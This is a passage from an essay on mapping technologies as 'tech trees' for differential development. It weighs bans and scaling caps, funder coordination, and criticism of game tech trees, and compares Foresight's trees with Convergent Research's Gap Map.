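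Milder methods sometimes work. Sandberg finds that bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because many people wanted it and code is easy to copy.

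Nielsen adds that an imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. A tree could show where a delay would be practical. The best place would be a step that depends on something scarce and is required for the danger but not for the protection. For instance, the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used this to restrict China's access to those machines. But advanced chips have many uses, so in the invented example they would be closer to A than to B.

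A government can also limit a technology's speed without stopping it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. The company learns by scaling up, which it cannot reverse, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gain. The regulator may know less than the company does and is unsure of the company's motives.

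Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company may never exceed the cap, and it pays nothing while it stays below. They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and whichever of these motives it has. Intuitively, if even a risk-loving company chooses to go slower than the cap, its caution is good for society too. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe, the effect Bostrom's proposal relies on.

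The model has only one company, so it does not solve the problem of a race. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor compliance.

### Who decides, and who else reads the map

Letting each funder decide separately creates a danger that Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. If a project would do more harm than good, and ten funders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective work, because only one funder has to recognise that a project is beneficial. That is a good argument for showing many funders the same tree, but it assumes that the project has little effect on other technologies. A funder who pays for C without noticing its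 effect on B may be the one who misjudges the project.

Choosing which technologies to speed up or delay also affects people who never fund research. Nielsen notes that differential technological development treats more technology as the solution to the problems technology causes, and so gives more power to the people who build it. The leads of Foresight's five original trees were almost all researchers or engineers. They were well placed to judge what was feasible, but had no special authority to decide which risks everyone else should accept.

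A public map of dangers could also help someone who wants to cause harm. In the invented example, an attacker could use the same tree that helps a funder decide to speed up C to learn that B is the only step between A and a weapon. The risk is greatest in biology, where a small group may be able to act on what it reads. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work openly, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

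Mapmakers could publish the protective branches and keep the dangerous ones private, or describe the dangers only in general terms. Many protective projects, such as better air filters or vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, reveal little about how to make a weapon. But secrecy would conflict with Foresight's original plan for a map that anyone could edit, and outsiders could not check whether the hidden part was right. Foresight's trees largely avoid the risk of helping an attacker because they leave out the branches most useful for an attack, but a funder would need to see those same branches to choose what to delay.

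### Defence without a central plan

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, offers a version of differential development that relies less on delay. His programme, d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Nielsen names the 2023 essay that introduced it, "My Techno-Optimism", as a favourite among broad works on the subject. The programme's emphasis on decentralisation contrasts with Bostrom's recommendation, in his 2002 paper, to develop surveillance vigorously because it would make regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

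The Existential Hope programme's AI Pathways project describes two scenarios. One is a future built on d/acc, in which many groups develop defensive and decentralised technologies. In the other, society keeps AI as a tool under human control. Scenarios like these can help people decide whether they want such a future, but a funder would still need something like the worked example, with real estimates, to decide what to pay for first.

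## Objections to the tech tree as a picture of technology

Hardly anyone has published criticism of Foresight's own trees, apart from Wes Chow's critique for the 2022 hackathon and a few online comments on the secure AI tree. Critics have written far more about tech trees in general, mostly the ones in strategy games. Some of the faults they find in game trees don't apply to a map made for funders.

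### Progress in a fixed order

Technological determinism is the belief that technology drives social change and itself follows an inevitable course. In *Technology Trees* (2012), Tuur Ghys looked for it in four bestselling games: *Age of Empires*, *Empire Earth*, *Rise of Nations* and *Civilization IV*. Ghys played them for 160 hours, interviewed their lead designers by email, and found determinism in three forms. All four games make players research technologies in a set sequence. Some also make social change depend on inventions, as when bronze working makes slavery possible in *Civilization IV*. *Age of Empires* also defines peoples by what they can never invent. The Greeks, for example, cannot have monotheism.

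The sequences look stranger the further one follows them. In *Civilization IV*, robotics requires mysticism. Philosophy requires meditation, which requires mysticism. Nationalism requires either philosophy or divine right, which also requires mysticism. The chain then runs from nationalism through constitutions, corporations, replaceable parts, industrialism and plastics to robotics.

Earlier *Civilization* games made a simpler mistake by requiring the Alphabet before Writing, although people wrote for more than a thousand years before anyone had an alphabet. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of *Civilization IV*, told Ghys that this had annoyed players for years and that the series took four versions to fix it. Even then, a civilisation without an alphabet could not reach Literature or Drama, and Johnson acknowledged that China is a counterexample.

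*Playing Games with Technology* extends this kind of criticism to the whole *Civilization* series, and warns that players may accept the games' assumptions about history uncritically. But many of the faults have practical causes. Johnson said that players need to know what they will get for their research, or they have no reason to choose one path over another. The designers of *Age of Empires* left Persia without coinage, though it was famous for using it, because coinage worked better in the game for another civilisation. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* also points out that deterministic trees are much easier to design than systems in which society shapes technology.

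Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer who also evaluates AI systems, uses this to defend tech trees in the magazine Asterisk. Fortier-Dubois argues that the usual criticism is valid but applies mostly to decisions that make a game playable. Fortier-Dubois built a tree of real inventions, from stone tools to robotaxis, to show what a tree can do without that constraint. A technology usually gets a node if it has its own Wikipedia page and provides a new capability. It is linked to an earlier technology if a source describes it as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of that technology.

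The result is not linear. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the revolving camera that the astronomer Pierre Janssen designed to photograph Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the movie camera from Thomas Edison's laboratory.

Fortier-Dubois concludes that technologies "really do follow a tree structure", or more precisely a directed acyclic graph. This is true, but only because an invention cannot influence one that came before it. A map of past influences will never contain a loop if every link runs from an earlier date to a later one, but this doesn't show that any of the links were necessary. For example, someone would surely have built a movie camera in a world without revolvers. Foresight's trees need to show necessary links, because a funder wants to know what a goal requires rather than what might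 inspire it.

The historical tree is also far from complete. It had over 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections when the essay appeared, and 2,250 technologies and 3,000 connections by the time of a 2026 interview, New Books Network's *The Universal Tech Tree*. That is only about 1.3 connections per technology, which must be too few. Readers noticed that the gas turbine had no predecessors and that the tree covered little of metallurgy and textiles. One reader traced a doubtful date for the screw-cutting lathe to Wikipedia, the tree's main source.

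Ghys found no textile technology in any of the four games, despite the importance of spinning machines to the industrial revolution. Game design can explain that omission, since cloth is hard to turn into an advantage for the player, but not thin coverage in a tree that wasn't made for a game. Some of the bias may come from what mapmakers find interesting.

The placement of even a well-researched node can be arbitrary. Fortier-Dubois could have dated the light-emitting diode to 1927, when a Soviet scientist made a working one, to 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or to 1968, when the first practical displays appeared. Inventions that don't exist yet are even harder to place, and Fortier-Dubois does not think anyone can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology.

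### Steps that nobody can foresee

A game's designer knows every technology in its tech tree, but Foresight's builders have to guess at future technologies, with help from the experts they interview. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman (2015) give a reason to distrust such guesses. They accept that setting an objective works for modest aims, such as making a factory 5% more efficient, but argue that setting an ambitious one can prevent the discoveries that would have led to it.

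The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose a picture, the site produced slightly different "offspring", and the user picked one to breed from next. Users could publish their results for others to continue. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, Stanley said that people found almost all the interesting images, including a skull and a butterfly, without trying to make them. The researchers then gave an automated search a target image and had it breed from the pictures that matched the target best. It failed on all but the simplest targets. The pictures that led to the skull did not look like skulls, so a search for skulls would have discarded them.

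Stanley applies this to technology by imagining that someone had gathered the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and told them to build a computer. They would not have known that they needed electricity, and would have abandoned the work that might eventually have led to it. The project would have produced no computer and fewer of the discoveries that computers depend on.

The historical tree includes a real example from 1857, when the German glassblower Heinrich Geissler made glass tubes of low-pressure gas that glowed when a current passed through them. People bought them as novelties, but they led to the vacuum tubes in early electronic computers. Charles Babbage had already designed a mechanical computer, so someone could have drawn a tech tree for computing at the time. It would have included gears and punched cards, but probably not Geissler's tubes.

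The Picbreeder search, however, scored each picture by its resemblance to the goal, whereas the builder of a tech tree works backwards by asking what the goal requires. A requirement can look nothing like the goal. Noble gases, for example, do not resemble a revived body, but anyone who knows that ice crystals destroy tissue can see why the gases might matter for cryonics. Working backwards fails when nobody knows enough to say what would have to exist just before the goal.

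*A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* (Marblestone, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Adam Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that looks for bottlenecks in science and starts organisations to remove them, and led it until December 2026. Marblestone thinks mapping works well for problems with well-defined physical constraints, such as recording the activity of a whole mouse brain. Human-level play at Go or Atari games would have been hard to map in advance, because nobody knew what a solution would need and there is no "physics" of intelligence comparable to the physics of electromagnetism.

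By this standard, Foresight's asteroid mining tree is more credible than its longevity tree, since engineers understand orbits much better than biologists understand ageing. The secure AI tree is mixed, because cryptographers can state exactly what secure multi-party computation has to achieve, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI agent that reliably acts as people intend. Ćirković's reply to sceptics, that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, does not address this problem, because Stanley and Lehman think many ambitious goals are possible but doubt that people can see in advance how to reach them.

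Stanley grants that an objective is reasonable when the goal is one step away. The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, a former entrepreneur, was willing to look a few steps ahead, and observed that by about 1940 the computer was within two or three steps. A tree for computing would have been useful then. The nodes closest to the present are therefore the most trustworthy, and they are also the ones a funder can pay for now. But a funder chooses a near step largely for what it leads to, so a mistake later in the tree can still misdirect the money.

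### Several routes to the same place

In the notes to the map on Foresight's website, Gratton conceded that the arrows showed "only a rough time ordering" and that there were good arguments for reversing several of them. For example, people might achieve uploading (copying a mind into a computer) without nanotechnology, and uploading might then lead to AI, and AI to nanotechnology. Gratton left such ambiguities out to keep the map simple. Quantum computing had no arrows because Gratton thought it would speed up other technologies without being necessary or sufficient for them.

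A map that showed both orders would contain a loop, with uploading leading to nanotechnology and nanotechnology leading to uploading. Each order makes sense by itself, so the builder has to choose one or keep two versions of the map.

Alternative routes cause trouble even when the order is clear, as with the four possible ways to improve gene therapy. *Civilization IV* handles this by distinguishing what Ghys calls "and-ports" from "or-ports". The compass needs both iron working and sailing, while either flight or artillery can lead to rocketry. Some technologies have one fixed requirement and a choice for the other.

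The difference changes what a funder should do. Suppose a capability has two prerequisites, one that takes three years and one that takes six. Separate teams start on both at once, and each has an independent 50% chance of success.

| | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait if both teams succeed | 6 years | 3 years |
| Chance of reaching the capability | 25% | 75% |
| Best step to speed up | The six-year one | The three-year one |
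| How to block the capability | Stop either team | Stop both teams |

If the prerequisites take *a* and *b* years, the wait is max(*a*, *b*) when both are necessary and min(*a*, *b*) when either is enough. A funder who mistakes one case for the other could pay to speed up the wrong step and gain nothing. The mistake is worse with a dangerous technology, where a government might block one route and believe it had blocked them all.

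A builder can fix this by marking each set of links as "all of these" or "any of these", but only for the routes the builder knows. Rutt pointed out that people can also build computers from gears or electromechanical relays. Stanley replied that having many routes does not make a hard goal easier to plan for, because nearly all of them will be counterintuitive. Even in a game, players find routes that the designers did not emphasise. Competitive players of *Age of Empires* discovered that gathering berries and hunting fed their people more efficiently than farming, and began to reach the Bronze Age about a minute sooner.

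### Money, institutions and skill

Duettmann accepted that reality is more complex than a game, and hoped a crowd would correct the many errors in the first maps. But correcting the technical links would not be enough, because much of what delays a technology is not technical. A capability can be technically feasible for years while nobody wants to pay for it or no institution is suited to building it. It may also depend on skills that people learn mainly by practice. Geissler specialised in making scientific instruments, and a node for "glass tubes" would not show how much depended on finding someone as skilled with glass as he was.

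Game designers have done more than most makers of technology maps to include institutions and beliefs. Machines make up only 30% of the technologies in the four games Ghys studied. The rest include guilds, coinage and feudalism, and monotheism is the only technology that appears in all four games. In *Civilization IV*, paper requires either civil service or theology, which Ghys takes to mean that bureaucracies or religions created the demand for it.

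Fortier-Dubois left out political events and business models because the project would otherwise have become unmanageable. In the 2000s, the science historian James Burke tried something broader with the Knowledge Web, a huge graph connecting people as well as ideas, but the software no longer seems to be available.

Games also have a player with what Ghys calls "godlike control", who picks a technology, pays for it and gets it. Nobody has that power over longevity research, where two funders may pay for the same step while another step goes unfunded. Foresight's trees help a little by showing who is already working on each part, but the funders still have to coordinate among themselves.

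### A list instead of a tree

Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, published in April 2025, covers 20 fields. It matches gaps in research with "foundational capabilities", meaning tools, technologies or datasets that could fill them, and lists relevant organisations, papers and proposals for each. Convergent Research describes it as an illustrative tool, not a comprehensive survey or a "prioritized roadmap". Readers can view the map as a graph, but its basic links are between gaps and capabilities, and it doesn't arrange technologies in a sequence.

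This format avoids several of the objections because it doesn't set out a sequence, which could be wrong, or work back from a distant goal. Money and institutions fit in easily, so the map includes new grant programmes and research institutes whose scientists would not have to apply for outside funding, alongside nasal sprays against respiratory infections. But a reader cannot see which capability has to come first or which one would make many others possible. Convergent hopes to add information about urgency and likely impact. It also still uses the tree metaphor. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* describes the organisation's work as mapping what is missing from "the trunk of the tech tree".

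Foresight's secure AI tree is closer to this format than to the tech tree in *Civilization*. It also does not put its capabilities in order, so the complaint about fixed sequences hardly applies to it. The complaint applies more to the longevity tree, which has a path from frozen cells to a revived body.

The two formats have also led to some of the same conclusions. The Gap Map includes the extracellular matrix and better delivery of gene therapy, which were both concerns of Foresight's 2022 longevity workshop. Convergent drew on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others, much as King relied on experts, so the interviews may matter more than the shape of the diagram. The agreement is only weak evidence for that, because the two groups have contacts in common. For example, Convergent thanks Eric Drexler, Foresight's co-founder, for contributing to the Gap Map.
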